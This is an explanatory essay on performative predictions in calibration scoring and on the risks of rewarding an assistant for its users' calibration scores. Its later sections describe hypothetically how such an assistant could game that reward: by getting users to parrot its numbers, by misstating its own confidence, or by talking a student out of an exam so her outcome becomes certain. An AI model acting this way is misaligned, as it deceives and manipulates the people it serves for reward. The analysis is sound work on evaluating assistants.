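Calibration scoring normally assumes that the probabilities people give to statements don't affect whether those statements come true. This is reasonable for trivia questions but not for a student's forecast that they will pass an exam. Researchers call a forecast that affects its own outcome a *performative prediction*.

Suppose a student's chance of passing is 30% plus half of her confidence, because confidence makes her study harder. If she is 60% sure she will pass, her chance is also 60%, so her forecast is accurate and her expected Brier score is 0.24. An assistant then encourages her until she is 90% sure, which raises her chance to 75%. She is now overconfident by 15 points, but her expected score has improved to 0.21.

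The improvement comes from the uncertainty term, which falls from 0.24 to 0.1875 because the outcome has become more predictable, while calibration error rises from 0 to 0.0225. If the statements had been fixed, the uncertainty term would have cancelled out of the comparison. The student's confidence is still inflated, but the inflation has helped her somewhat.

Confidence can also make a student complacent and lower her chance of passing. If her chance is 90% minus half her confidence, going from 60% to 90% sure lowers it from 60% to 45%, and her expected score worsens from 0.24 to 0.45.

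Performative predictions also remove the guarantee that honesty gives the best expected score. The first student would expect an even better score, 0.20, if she could make herself 100% sure, although her chance of passing would then be only 80%. In *Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) call a prediction a *fixed point* if it matches what the forecaster believes after making it, as with the student who is 60% sure. They show that under ordinary proper scoring rules, the prediction with the best expected score is usually not a fixed point. For yes/no questions, they can design rules that bring the best prediction as close to a fixed point as they like, provided that the prediction's influence is limited. They prove that this is impossible for questions with more than two outcomes.

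The simplest solution is to choose questions whose answers participants can't affect. A researcher who wants to study exam forecasts should compare the groups' pass rates as well as their calibration scores, since an assistant that helps more students pass may be worth using even if it makes them somewhat overconfident.

### Training an assistant on its users' scores

If calibration scores measure how well an assistant informs people, developers might want to reward the assistant for improving those scores. Linguistic calibration, a 2024 method, does something similar with simulated readers. Rewarding an assistant for real users' scores could cause several problems.

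The assistant might improve users' scores by getting them to copy its probabilities. This would be an easy way to do it if the assistant knew more than the users and its probabilities were well calibrated. Someone who repeats "80%" without understanding why gets the same score as someone who reached 80% by weighing the evidence. A further round of new questions, answered without the AI, would help distinguish the two.

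An assistant rewarded for its users' calibration might also hedge. If the reward counted only calibration error, the assistant could get a perfect score by leaving everyone at 50% on a list where half the statements are true. The Brier score removes that loophole because it also rewards resolution, but it can still encourage the assistant to misstate its confidence. If users become 80% sure when they hear "70%", an assistant that believes 70% could get a better reward by saying 60%. This might improve users' beliefs, but it would mislead anyone who took the number literally.

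With performative predictions, the assistant could earn a reward by making users' lives more predictable. A student with a 60% chance of passing an exam has an expected Brier score of at least 0.24. If the assistant persuades her not to take it, she can predict with certainty that she won't pass, and get a perfect score of zero.

These problems concern the power to change people as well as to inform them. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a way to measure how much a company can change its users by changing its algorithm:

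performative power = the largest value, over all actions f available to the company, of the average over users u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is what a user does under the current system, z_f(u) is what the same user would do if the company took action f instead, and "dist" measures the distance between them. A researcher could apply this to beliefs by letting z be the probability the user assigns to a statement.

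The conspiracy experiments provide a rough example. Suppose a company's assistant argues against conspiracy theories, and the company could instruct it to argue for them. In the first experiment, the two groups' changes in belief differed by 25.7 points on a 100-point scale. If the company's users responded the same way, the company's performative power over these beliefs would be at least 25.7 points. It could be higher, because the company might have more effective options, and because the average distance between two sets of beliefs can exceed the difference between their averages.

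Performative power measures how far a company could move people, whether or not it does, but not whether they would end up closer to the truth. Calibration scoring adds that information, but it can miss large changes in users' probabilities. The user in the third section who became surer and somewhat more accurate changed each judgment by at least 30 points, but their Brier score changed by only 0.01. A study of an assistant's influence should therefore report how far users' probabilities moved on average, alongside the change in their scores.
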